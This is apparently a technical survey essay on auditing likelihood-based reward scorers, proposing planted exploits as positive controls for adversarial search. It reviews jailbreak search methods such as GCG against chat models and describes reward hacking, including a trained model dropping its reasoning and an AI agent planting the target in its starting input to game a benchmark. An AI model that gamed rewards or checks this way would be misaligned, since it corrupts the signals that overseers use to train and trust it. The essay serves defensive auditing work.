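# Planted exploits as positive controls for adversarial search against likelihood-based reward scorers

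## Likelihood scorers and what a failed search leaves unknown

A likelihood scorer is a language model used to score other text. It rewards a string according to how much more probable the string makes a known target, such as the next line of a derivation or the reference answer to an exam question. The score is attractive as a training signal because it needs no human grader or answer-checking program. But some strings might raise the target's probability while carrying no information about the target, and a system in training would learn to write them. An exploit here is any input that raises the reward without having the quality that the reward's designers want to measure.

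Auditors use automated adversarial search to look for exploits, which are strings that score high but should score low. A search that finds none is hard to interpret. One remedy, familiar from laboratory practice, is to train a known weakness (a planted exploit) into a copy of the scorer and check that the same search finds it. No published study appears to have followed this full procedure on a likelihood scorer, so much of the relevant evidence comes from other kinds of model.

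### From next-token probabilities to likelihood lift

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it returns a probability for every token that could come next. A chatbot generates text by repeatedly drawing from these probabilities. The same model can also score text that somebody else wrote, using the probability it gave at each position to the token that actually follows. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole passage. Because this product soon becomes unwieldy, practitioners add the natural logarithms of the probabilities instead. A token with probability 1 contributes 0, one with probability 1/2 contributes −0.69, and one with probability 1/100 contributes −4.6.

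Ranard (2026), in *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text*, turns this into a measure of how much a string helps. The set-up has four parts. J is the scorer. X is the visible context in the scorer's prompt. Y is the hidden target, a continuation of T tokens that really occurs in some document. Z is the auxiliary string, which the system under evaluation writes without having seen Y. The average log-probability that J gives to the target's tokens after any prompt P is

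$$L(P) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_J(y_t \mid P, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}),$$

and the likelihood lift of Z is the rise in average log-probability that comes from including it:

$$\Delta_J = L(X, Z) - L(X).$$

A lift of 0.3 means that each target token became about 1.35 times as probable, on a geometric average. Over a target of 50 tokens, this multiplies the probability of the whole passage by more than three million.

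The scorer predicts Y with Z in front of it, without checking whether Z is true, relevant or even legible. A language model used as a judge instead grades the answer itself, and attackers have won approval from such judges with as little as a colon. Likelihood scoring also differs from rewarding a model for the likelihood of its own output. In an ablation in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), a reward of this kind raised the average log-likelihood of responses from −1.50 to −0.68 while their rated quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The trained model had drifted into long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict. A fixed hidden target prevents this exploit because writing predictable text does not change Y, but Z can still be manipulated.

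### Why anyone would train on such a score

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that it produces more of whatever earns a reward. For mathematics and code, the reward can come from a program that compares the final answer with a key or runs the code against tests. Most questions have no such program. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can write adequate rules for free-form answers, because natural language has too many ways of saying the same thing. They instead use the probability that the model assigns to the reference answer after its own reasoning. Here the reasoning is Z and the reference answer is Y.

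The reward depends heavily on how token probabilities are combined into one number. Multiplying them makes the reward very sensitive to a single unlikely token. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the token probabilities (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9) differ only in one unlikely token, perhaps a synonym. The products differ fivefold, while the averages are 0.54 and 0.55. Yu and colleagues therefore use the average, subtract the same average computed without the reasoning, and clip the result to between 0 and 1. The subtraction makes this an early method similar to likelihood lift.

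Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) make the most systematic comparison in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They trained a Llama model and a Qwen model, each with about three billion parameters, with several versions of the reward on four datasets. On short mathematical answers, the versions did about equally well. On the MATH benchmark, for instance, the Llama model's most likely answer was right 43.3% of the time after training on log-probability, 44.2% after plain probability and 42.7% after ordinary right-or-wrong rewards.

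Probability and log-probability rewards behave differently on long answers. Suppose a reference proof has 200 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.7. The probability of the whole proof is then around 10⁻³¹. Raising every token's probability to 0.75 increases this to around 10⁻²⁵, but both values are so close to zero that a plain probability reward barely changes. The log-probability per token rises from −0.36 to −0.29, a difference that a training algorithm can use. Experiments on a set of written proofs showed the same pattern. The plain probability reward left the Llama model's average log-probability at −1.286, almost where it started, while the log-probability reward raised it to −1.112. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that log-probability is the only option that works well everywhere.

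The gain on long answers deserves some suspicion, though. Ordinary supervised training on the proofs, with no reasoning, reached −1.113. Under the log-probability reward, the model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to about nine, most of them formatting. The reward rose because the model stopped writing out its reasoning and learned the answers instead. Kwiatkowski and colleagues cannot fully explain this, and it is not an adversarial exploit, but it shows that a likelihood reward can rise without Z becoming more informative.

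In these experiments the model in training is also the scorer. Other methods keep the scorer fixed. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, survey the whole family, and the member closest to likelihood lift is VR-CLI, a method for training story-writing models. It asks whether a generated plan makes the real next chapter more predictable to a frozen model. The measure is perplexity, the exponential of the negative average log-likelihood, and the reward is

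$$100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(Y \mid X, Z)}{\mathrm{PPL}(Y \mid X)}\right) = 100 \times \left(1 - e^{-\Delta_J}\right),$$

where the right-hand side follows directly from the definitions. VR-CLI thus rewards likelihood lift on a different scale. A frozen scorer has the advantage that its standard does not shift during training. By the same token, a string that fools it on the first day will still fool it on the last.

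Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, trained small Qwen models on the log-likelihood of the reference answer and compared the result with right-or-wrong rewards on the same data. Average accuracy was level on mathematics and science (31.49% against 31.48%) and somewhat better on general-knowledge benchmarks (36.37% against 34.56%). Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, note that probability rewards give too little credit to correct paraphrases. That error lowers an honest model's reward. Exploits are errors in the other direction, and subtracting a baseline protects against them less than one might hope. As Yang and colleagues observe of Yu and colleagues' version, the subtraction controls for how predictable the answer already was but does not identify a causal effect of the reasoning. A positive lift therefore shows that Z helped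 the scorer, but not how it helped.

### Ranard's benchmark and its controls

Ranard's study is the most direct attempt so far, at least for one task, to find out how forecasts raise likelihood scores. It uses several commercial models to forecast hidden equations, without training a predictor, and tests whether their forecasts raise the score legitimately or by exploiting the scorer.

The test equations come from 138 recent manuscripts in quantum physics, high-energy theory and mathematical physics. A script finds displayed equations preceded by at least 10,000 characters of paper, cuts each one at a relation or operator sign in its middle third, and takes the remainder, between 50 and 400 characters, as the target Y. This produces 1,363 cuts, at most ten from any one paper. The predictor receives the preceding 10,000 characters and the visible part of the equation, and writes a continuation,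 Z. The scorer receives a much shorter prompt, which contains the label "First equation", the visible part followed by Z, the label "Same equation", and the visible part again. It must then predict Y. Ranard designed this prompt so that the scorer would naturally copy Z. If Z is correct, copying it yields Y almost with certainty.

Two open-weight models served as scorers: Qwen3-8B, with about eight billion parameters, and the far larger Kimi K2.6. Ranard did not use raw log-likelihood as the headline score. Once a forecast has matched the target for several tokens, the scorer becomes very confident in the rest of it, so that a later deviation, even a mathematically harmless one, brings an enormous penalty. The remedy is a floor of −2 per token. With λₜ for the log-probability of the t-th target token,

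$$\mathrm{clipLL}_2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max(\lambda_t, -2).$$

In a toy example of this effect, the true suffix is X + A + B and the forecast is X + B + A. Under Qwen3-8B, the forecast scores −0.713 raw and −0.407 clipped, compared with −3.305 and −1.543 for a scaffold without a forecast. The scorer recovers immediately after the mismatch and gives the final B a probability of 0.993.

With the floor, forecasts from GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, do better than a control made of ordinary paper text, but without it they do worse. The stronger predictors rank the same either way. Any target token with a probability below about 13.5% scores −2, so an attacker gains nothing by raising a token's probability from one in a million to one in ten. The score is flat in that range, which would hinder a search that follows its slope. Ranard had this problem when training a scorer on the clipped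 objective in a related experiment, and added a small unclipped penalty to restore a slope.

On the full set, every predictor beat the paper-text control under both scorers. With Qwen3-8B as the scorer, the clipped lift over that control was 0.201 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting, 0.184 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at medium, and 0.108 for GPT-5.4 nano at high. Within each model family, lift increased with the amount of reasoning.

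The toy cases already show that lift can be misleading. When Ranard replaced the scaffold with the single sentence "Here are some equations involving some sums", the clipped score rose by 0.440 over the empty scaffold. A forecast with a wrong symbol, X + Y, gained 0.642. This is probably partly because the empty scaffold is a poor baseline. It shows the scorer a "first equation" that breaks off at the cut, which is a bad example to copy. Whatever the reason, an empty scaffold is easy to beat, and Ranard set up a series of harder tests. The figures below are for Qwen3-8B and for GPT-5.5 at high reasoning.

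| What the scorer receives | Clipped lift over empty scaffold | Standard error | Cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent paper text, same budget as the forecast | 0.096 | 0.006 | 731 |
| Recent paper text, triple budget | 0.164 | 0.007 | 731 |
| Context only, with a fine-tuned scorer | 0.200 | 0.017 | 220 |
| GPT-5.5 forecast | 0.298 | 0.010 | 731 |
| The true suffix itself | 0.569 | 0.013 | 731 |

The two paper-text controls test the simplest shortcut, which is to fill Z with nearby source text. The budget is the length of the target plus 40 characters, and the scorer receives the text without the scaffold. In a pilot, placing the same text inside the scaffold gave no improvement over leaving the scaffold empty. Tripling the budget helps, but the forecast still scores 0.134 better.

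A different kind of control uses a fine-tuned scorer. Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a smaller, specialised set of texts, which adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, for the new task. Ranard used a low-rank adapter, which leaves the original weights unchanged. For each chosen weight matrix, it trains two thin matrices and adds their product to that matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Ranard trained the adapter to predict equation suffixes from context alone, with no forecast in the prompt, and then tested it on papers outside the training set.

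A well-chosen Z might prime the scorer for this sort of task, for example by signalling the format or the field, without predicting anything. Fine-tuning can have the same effect by changing the scorer's weights instead of its input. It has many more numbers to adjust and an efficient method for adjusting them, so it ought to capture most of what generic priming could achieve. If forecasts still do better, generic priming does not account for their lift.

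GPT-5.5's forecasts beat the fine-tuned control. Some of the papers had been used to train the adapter, so this comparison covers only 220 cuts from 25 papers, while the other rows of the table cover 731 cuts from 74 papers. Subtracting 0.200 from 0.298 therefore overstates the advantage. On the shared cuts it is 0.082, with a standard error of 0.013, which is still more than six standard errors from zero. GPT-5.4 nano's forecasts did not beat the control. Some of nano's lift may well come from genuine prediction, but this test cannot separate that from the lift a well-primed scorer gets from context alone.

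### What the audit did not test

The controls cover strategies that use Z for something other than a forecast. Ranard acknowledges that they do not cover a predictor that makes a real forecast and adds a little priming, or odd strings that act on the scorer in ways no natural fine-tuning would reproduce. The main limitation is that nobody optimised Z. Every string in the study came from a model trying to predict an equation or from the paper itself. Ranard writes that testing the remaining strategies would require "optimizing Z directly against a frozen scaffold-aware scorer", and names stronger adversarial searches and a small reinforcement-learning pilot as next steps.

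Fine-tuning can reasonably be considered the more flexible attack for generic priming, but it doesn't give an upper bound on what a string could do. An adapter trained on many papers finds adjustments that help on average and that gradient descent reaches easily, so its results provide little evidence about the single worst possible string.

Ranard gives another reason to think the remaining danger is limited. A string that carries no information about the particular target should not come close to the true suffix's 0.569 across many different equations. Honest forecasts already come close on some of them, with 16.3% of GPT-5.5's forecasts scoring −0.10 or better, where the maximum is 0, and an attack would have to compete with those. This argument is persuasive for exploits that replace forecasting but much less so for exploits that accompany it, because the differences that training would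 have to pick up are tiny. Under Qwen3-8B, the gain from GPT-5.5 without reasoning to GPT-5.5 with high reasoning is 0.035 per token, and the last step, from medium to high, is 0.004. A stock phrase that added 0.04 to any forecast would raise the score more than high reasoning does.

The margins are even smaller on longer text. In Ranard's test on continuations of mixed prose and mathematics, GPT-5.5's advantage over recent context was 0.035 on the first 50 tokens and 0.011 over 400. A context-only control with its own training overtook the forecasts more easily in that setting. Ranard therefore fine-tuned a scorer to handle the scaffold, as a reward designer might do before freezing the scorer, and treated the comparison as exploratory.

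Fixed sets of test strings also have a more general limitation. Gupta and Joshi point out that nearly all published error rates for verifiers come from such sets, but the outputs a verifier scores in training change as the model learns. They suspect that tests on fixed sets understate how often a trained model will find an exploitable error, though no study has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

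### When a search finds nothing

Ranard proposes searching for strings that raise the likelihood of many targets at once. How an auditor can do this depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the auditor has the model's weights and can compute derivatives, which indicate how the score would respond to a change in each token. A gradient-guided search uses these derivatives to decide which tokens to swap. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit strings and see their scores, so the search relies on informed trial and error. Ranard obtained token probabilities through a commercial interface, but both scorers have public weights, so either approach is possible, and takes far less compute on the smaller scorer.

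A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens gives more than 10¹⁰³ possible strings of just 20 tokens, so any search can cover only a tiny fraction of them. It stops when its search budget runs out, which is the number of iterations, scorer queries and hours of computation the auditor allows.

If the best string at that point scores no better than ordinary paper text, the scorer may be sound, meaning that no string of the permitted length raises the likelihood of many targets without giving information about them. Or the search may be weak. It may have stopped too early, started in a region without exploits, tried only fluent English when the exploit is gibberish, or followed a slope that the floor at −2 had flattened. A search that would catch such an exploit nineteen times in twenty and one that would catch it once in twenty can produce the same list of strings with unremarkable scores. Running the same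 search for longer does not settle the matter, since a method that cannot reach a certain kind of string will miss it however long it runs. To tell a weak search from a sound scorer, the auditor has to try the search on a scorer known to have an exploit.

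## Testing a search where an answer is known to exist

A copy of the scorer with a planted exploit serves as a positive control for an adversarial search. The experimenter knows the exploit is there and checks whether the search finds it. Similarly, a laboratory that tests blood samples for a virus also tests a sample that certainly contains the virus. If that sample comes back negative, the laboratory cannot trust the day's other negatives either.

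The argument assumes that the copy contains an exploit the search could return, that the auditor runs the same search on the copy as on the original, and that the copy is no harder to search than the original. If these assumptions hold and the search finds nothing in the copy, the search is too weak for its failure on the original to count as evidence that the original is sound.

The auditor can confirm that the exploit exists by submitting the planted string and checking the reward. The string must also be one that the search could try, so a planted 30-token phrase cannot test a search that only tries 20-token strings.

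Running the same search means keeping the algorithm, starting strings, objective and budget unchanged. An auditor whose search fails on the copy will naturally improve it until it passes. That is fine as long as the auditor then runs the improved search on the original scorer, because the old negative result came from a search that failed its control.

The relative difficulty of searching the two scorers is much harder to establish. Planting an exploit might flatten the slope that a gradient-guided search follows. Or the exploit might be one exact string, with no partial reward for near misses, which almost any search would fail to find. In either case, the search could fail because of how the auditor planted the exploit. Nobody can directly measure how hard the original scorer is to search, since that would require knowing its exploits. Instead, the auditor can change as little of the scorer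 as possible and compare the search with a simple baseline.

A failed control does not show that the original scorer has an exploit. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compare a failed control to a mistake in a mathematical proof: the theorem may still be true, but the proof gives no reason to believe it. Passing the control is necessary for trusting a negative result but not sufficient, because the planted exploit may have been easy to find or the search may have been lucky, and a real exploit may be better hidden or of a different kind.

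### Planting adversarial examples in image classifiers

Zimmermann and colleagues developed the best-documented version of this control for image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image changed so slightly that a person hardly notices, but enough to make the classifier mislabel it. Researchers usually limit how far each pixel may change, often to 8/255 of the full brightness range. An attack searches for an adversarial example within that limit, and a defence is a classifier designed to resist attacks. Designers of a defence report its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still labels correctly under attack. A weak attack makes this figure too high, so they face the same problem as the auditor of a scorer.

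*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, already recommends a control of this kind. It advises researchers to try any new attack on models that are known to be insecure or were deliberately built to be, because it is easy to design an attack that would never work on any model. But this advice is one item near the end of a long checklist and comes with no procedure for building the insecure model.

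The binarization test of Zimmermann and colleagues supplies one. It replaces the classifier's many classes with two, separately for each test image, in such a way that an adversarial example must exist:

1. Keep everything except the last layer. A standard classifier consists of a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a linear readout, which turns those numbers into a score for each class. The test leaves the feature extractor frozen, so that most of what hindered the attack in the original defence still hinders it here.
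2. Sample images around the test image. In most of the experiments these were 999 random "inner points" inside the permitted limit and a single "boundary point" at a corner of it, where every pixel has changed by the full amount.
3. Train a new readout that gives the test image and the inner points one label and the boundary point the other. If no readout separates them perfectly, skip the image. Otherwise the boundary point is an adversarial example by construction, since it lies within the limit and gets a different label from the test image.
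4. Run the attack from the original evaluation on the new classifier, and record whether it finds any image within the limit that gets the other label. The share of test images on which it succeeds is the test score. Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 images and set the pass mark at 0.95.
5. Run a random search on the same classifier, with roughly as many random images as the attack uses queries, and record its success rate too.

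The new readout's weights are also rescaled so that its outputs cover the same range as the original's. Some weak attacks fail only because a classifier's outputs are very large or very small, and they would pass a control that removed this obstacle.

The random search shows how hard the test is. If random images succeed on three out of four attempts, an attack's success means very little. Designers can make the test harder by adding inner points, because the readout then learns to give the ordinary label to more of the surrounding space, or easier by adding boundary points. They can also make it harder by setting the readout's dividing line nearer to the boundary point, which shrinks the region of successful images.

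Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. If the attack never reaches that rate, it has failed. If it does, the researcher compares it with random search on that version. This comparison matters more than reaching near-perfect success, because many bad attacks will pass a test that is easy enough.

### Eleven failures and two misleading passes

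Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the evaluations of thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2021, and eleven evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences with stronger attacks, which confirmed that the original attacks had been too weak, but nobody had yet broken the other two.

One of these was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues, with a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%. The attack behind that figure scored 0.04 on the binarization test, meaning it missed the adversarial example for 96% of the images, although every image had one. Zimmermann and colleagues then found a bug in the code for the batch normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through a network using averages collected in training. These averages should stay fixed after training, but they kept changing during the evaluation, so the model changed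 while the attack was running.

Zimmermann and colleagues froze the averages and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75. The test score rose to 1.0. When they ran the corrected attack on the original defence, its robust accuracy fell to at most 1%. They report the two changes together, so we cannot tell how much each contributed to the improvement. The initial test score of 0.04 was enough to discredit the evaluation before anyone had broken the defence or found the bug, but someone had to read the code to find it.

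The other unbroken defence paired a classifier with a detector that rejects suspicious images. An attack on such a system has to change the label and avoid detection, so the control has to test both. In the regular version of the test, the boundary point is an image that the detector accepts. But the detector was designed for a different classification problem and may reject hardly anything in the new one, in which case an attack that ignores the detector could pass. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore added an inverted test, which reverses the detector's decision so that the attack has to find an image the detector would normally reject. An attack must pass both versions.

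The original attack on this defence ignored the detector and scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. A new attack that accounted for the detector scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%. The same precaution would make sense for a likelihood scorer behind a filter that rejects gibberish. If the filter accepts the planted string and everything near it, a search that ignores the filter can pass the control and then waste its whole budget on strings that the real system would reject.

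Two flawed evaluations passed the binarization test, for different reasons. In one, the attack worked, but the evaluation used it to try to move each image away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true label. When the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test could not reveal this mistake because its two-class classifier is always right about the unaltered image, so the predicted and true labels are the same. Like a unit test in programming, this control checks the attack on its own, not how the evaluation uses it. An auditor of a scorer could make a similar mistake by running the search correctly on the planted copy and then using the wrong prompt template on the original.

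In the other misleading pass, the test was too easy. Random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not lower this rate even with 9,999 inner points. They suspect many more inner points would have made the test hard enough.

The test also erred in the opposite direction. For four defences, the improved attacks that had broken them still fell short of the pass mark. Most of these attacks could probably be improved further. On one defence, the original attack gave a robust accuracy of 32.32%, a stronger one 8.16%, and a third 0.71%, and only the third kept a perfect score as the test became harder. But the second attack had plainly found real adversarial examples too. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that an overly difficult test can underestimate an attack, since the modified classifier may then be harder to attack than the original. A failed control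 is therefore weak evidence against a search unless there is good reason to think the planted weakness was reasonably easy to find.

The method does not transfer directly to likelihood scorers. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to adapt to classifiers that work "through likelihood estimations based on generative models". These choose the class whose model gives the image the highest probability, and have no separate readout to retrain. A language model does have a linear last layer, but it sets the probability of every token in the vocabulary, so retraining it to favour some targets would disturb all the others. The test also samples its points from a small box of permitted pixel changes, which has no equivalent in text. Planting an exploit in a likelihood scorer therefore requires another method, usually further training on examples that contain a trigger.

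### Finding the answer by brute force

An experimenter can also get a known answer without modifying the model, by trying strings until one works and then testing whether the search finds that string or a similar one. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues did this for language models in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), after their own negative result.

They had tried to make chatbots produce toxic phrases by inserting up to 30 tokens, chosen by one of two automated search methods, ARCA or GBDA. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) introduced ARCA, which improves a string one position at a time. It quickly estimates the score of every token that could go there, using derivatives, then computes the exact score for the most promising ones. GBDA gives each position a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, adjusts them by gradient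 descent, and finally takes the most probable token at each position. Against Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned to avoid toxic text, ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time and GBDA at most 1%. These low rates could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the searches were weak.

Carlini and colleagues built their test cases on GPT-2, a small, old model that is comparatively easy to attack. They took a piece of text from Wikipedia, put short strings in front of it, and recorded which token the model produced next. They tried either every possible string of a given length or a random million of them. For example, the next token after "Barack" is almost always "Obama", but if the preceding text is "The first name [", the model may close the bracket instead. They chose pieces of text with few possible continuations and made the rarest continuation the target. About one string in a million produced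 it. The search then succeeded if it found any string that produced the target.

The eight sets of test cases allowed the searches between 2 and 20 tokens. Because the searches did so badly, Carlini and colleagues also let them use several times as many tokens as the known solution needed.

| Tokens allowed | ARCA pass rate | GBDA pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
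| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives about 2.5 billion two-token strings. In a typical two-token case, about one string in a million is a solution, so there are around 2,500 solutions. Random search would have an even chance of finding one after roughly 700,000 attempts. A search that scores 512 candidates at each of 500 steps makes 256,000 attempts, and the same number of random strings would solve about 23% of such cases. Any pass rate on these tests should be compared with that of random search using the same number of queries.

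The results show that the failure on Vicuna cannot establish that Vicuna has no solutions, because the same searches usually miss solutions on an easier model. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would succeed against models like Vicuna, and one soon did. In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. GCG compares replacements across all positions in the string before it makes a swap, while an older method, AutoPrompt, picks one position and compares replacements only there. With 20 tokens and 500 steps, GCG made a seven-billion-parameter Vicuna model produce an exact harmful string in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt and none for GBDA.

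The 2023 pass rates therefore reflect two old methods and are weak evidence of what an auditor could achieve now. *Claudini* (2026) compares 33 published methods on a task where the search must find a fifteen-token input that makes a model produce ten random tokens. A solution should exist, since the input has room to ask the model to repeat the target. With equal computation, the average loss over five models (lower is better) was 11.01 for GBDA, 7.11 for ARCA, 4.43 for GCG and 3.23 for the best published method at its default settings. Methods designed by an AI agent reached 1.85. Another agent found that it could place the target inside the starting input, which gave an excellent loss without improving the search, and the experimenters excluded that result. A positive control has the same loophole if the search begins from text that contains part of the planted string.

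Known-answer tests also show where newer methods stop working. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) fed random inputs to a language model, recorded the output probabilities, and searched for the exact input. Their method, SODA, recovered 79.5% of inputs of one to ten tokens from a 33-million-parameter model, about four times as many as the next-best method. Recovery fell steeply with length, from every input of three tokens or fewer to 86.7% of those with seven tokens and 13.6% of those with ten. On the smallest GPT-2 model, SODA recovered 93.7% of five-token inputs but only 0.2% of ten-token inputs. Exact recovery is harder than finding any string that works, but the decline is steep enough that success with short planted strings is weak evidence that a search would find longer ones.

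Brute force has the advantage over planting that it leaves the model unchanged, so there is no risk that a modification made the search harder or easier. But it can only supply weaknesses that are common enough to find by chance. It would also take a lot of compute for a likelihood scorer, where the auditor wants strings that raise the likelihood of many targets. Testing a million strings on 100 targets each would take 100 million scorings, and might find nothing worth using as a control. An auditor who plants an exploit can choose its size and rarity.

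### Warning signs of a failing search

A cheaper alternative is to look at how the search behaved and check for signs of trouble. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list five such signs for attacks on image classifiers. They concern defences whose derivatives do not lead an attack towards adversarial examples, even though these exist:

- An attack that takes a single step does better than one that takes many.
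- An attack that sees only the outputs does better than one that uses derivatives.
- An attack with no limit on how far it may change the image still fails sometimes.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the attack missed.
- Loosening the limit does not make the attack more successful.

Each of these should be impossible, or nearly so, if the attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on derivatives that were unhelpful to an attacker. They broke six completely and one partially. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* adds the simple check of doubling the number of steps. If the attack then does better, the original search stopped too early.

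Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned checks of this kind into six automatic measurements. The first detects derivatives that are zero or impossible to compute, and the second detects a score that jumps around when the input barely changes. The third finds cases in which the attack passed through a successful input but returned a later, unsuccessful one, a bug they found in the four most widely used attack libraries. The fourth detects searches that were still making progress when they stopped. The fifth compares results on a stand-in model with those on the real target, and the sixth checks whether an attack without limits succeeds. When Pintor and colleagues applied the measurements and the corresponding repairs to seven defences, robust accuracies fell from between 32% and 95% to 9% or less.

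Unlike a control, these measurements help explain the failure. If a search was still improving when it stopped, the obvious remedy is more steps, but a score of 0.04 on the binarization test does not indicate what to fix. Most of the measurements also take little compute, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues needed about 2,500 GPU hours for their experiments on thirteen defences.

Their weakness is that they detect only problems somebody has thought of. Pintor and colleagues say that a stronger attack may still succeed when none of the signs appears. Researchers had nonetheless begun to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was robust, according to Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They tested a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the signs. In one comparison, the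 noise raised accuracy under a standard attack from 65.44% to 70.26%. When they averaged 25 noisy estimates of the derivatives at every step of the attack, accuracy fell to 62.70%, below that of the same network without noise. The noise had hidden the slope without making the classifier any more robust. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) notes that a researcher may be unable to tell whether a network is hiding its slope, because the right attack may not exist yet.

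A search that misses an answer known to exist has failed, whatever the cause, so a positive control does not depend on a list of known problems. It also works for any kind of search, including black-box methods that have no derivatives to inspect. It makes sense to use positive controls together with the warning signs, checking the warning signs first because they take little effort and help with repairs.

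Several of the signs also apply to likelihood scorers. For example, when every target token falls below Ranard's floor, the derivatives are exactly zero, which an auditor can detect before running a search. A black-box search that beats a gradient-guided one would be as suspicious here as it is with images.

An unlimited attack on an image is a small positive control, because it can always succeed by replacing the image with one from another class. The equivalent for a likelihood scorer is to pick a single target and let the search write anything, including the target itself. The auditor knows that the true continuation scores well and can measure its score by submitting it. If the search cannot get near that score, it has failed, and the auditor can find this out without planting an exploit. But this only tests whether the search can fit one known target. A content-free prefix has to raise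 the likelihood of many targets it was not fitted to, and the auditor has no true continuation to show how high the score could go in that case.

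## How far a fixed prefix can raise the likelihood of unseen text

A content-free prefix is a fixed auxiliary string, chosen without knowledge of the target, that raises the likelihood of many targets. An auditor who plants one in a copy of the scorer must choose its strength. If its effect is much larger than any the original scorer could contain, almost any search will find it, which makes the control too easy. For plain log-likelihood, a short calculation gives an upper bound on the effect. The bound does not hold for several rewards in use, including Ranard's floored score, and these allow another kind of exploit.

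### A ceiling set by the scorer's misfit

No prefix can make every continuation more likely. The scorer's probabilities for all possible 50-token strings, for example, add up to one with or without the prefix, so a prefix that raises some of them must lower others. It can still raise most of them. Nearly all 50-token strings are gibberish, and a prefix introducing random characters could raise their probabilities while lowering those of the comparatively few strings that people write. The claim that a prefix works on "any target" therefore means little until the auditor specifies where the targets come from, such as equation endings in recent physics papers.

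Let q be the true distribution of targets Y given the visible context X, and let p be the scorer's distribution. Let t be a prefix that the attacker fixes without seeing Y. Its expected total lift is the average of log p(Y | X, t) − log p(Y | X) over targets drawn from q. Adding and subtracting log q(Y | X) turns this into

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{p(Y\mid X,t)}{p(Y\mid X)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid X)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid X,t)\big) \le \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid X)\big).$$

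KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log q(Y) − log p(Y) over targets drawn from q. It measures how badly the scorer's predictions fit the targets. It is never negative, which gives the inequality, and it is zero when the two distributions agree. A content-free prefix can therefore only correct a misfit that the scorer already has. If the scorer's predictions match q exactly, no fixed prefix has a positive expected lift.

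*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) proves essentially the same identity for a single token. The method trains a model to write a short thought before predicting the next token of ordinary text, and rewards the resulting rise in log-likelihood. For any thought fixed in advance, the expected reward equals the fall in cross-entropy, and cross-entropy differs from KL only by a constant that depends on the text.

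Suppose that 80% of the displayed equations in a set of papers end with a punctuation mark, but the scorer assigns this a probability of 50%. The misfit at that position is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or 0.193. A prefix indicating that the author punctuates equations might move the scorer to 70%, for an expected lift of 0.167. Moving it to exactly 80% gives the full 0.193. If the prefix moves it to 95%, the lift drops to 0.053, and at 99% it is −0.236, because the scorer then assigns only a 1% probability to the unpunctuated endings that occur 20% of the time.

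The sentence about "equations involving some sums" in Ranard's toy case looks like this kind of repair. It raised the raw log-likelihood by 1.356 per token, although it contains none of the target's symbols. One equation cannot test a statement about averages, but such a large increase suggests that the scorer fitted the task badly before the sentence was added.

### Information and repair

The ceiling does not apply to every honest forecast. In Ranard's benchmark the predictor reads much more of the paper than the scorer does, so Z can carry news about Y that X does not contain. Averaged over contexts, forecasts and targets, the expected lift is

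$$I(Y;Z\mid X) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid X)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid X)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid X,Z)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid X,Z)\big).$$

The new term, I, is the mutual information, which measures how much reading Z reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows X. It is zero for a fixed prefix. Ranard describes the benchmark's purpose as, roughly, maximising this term.

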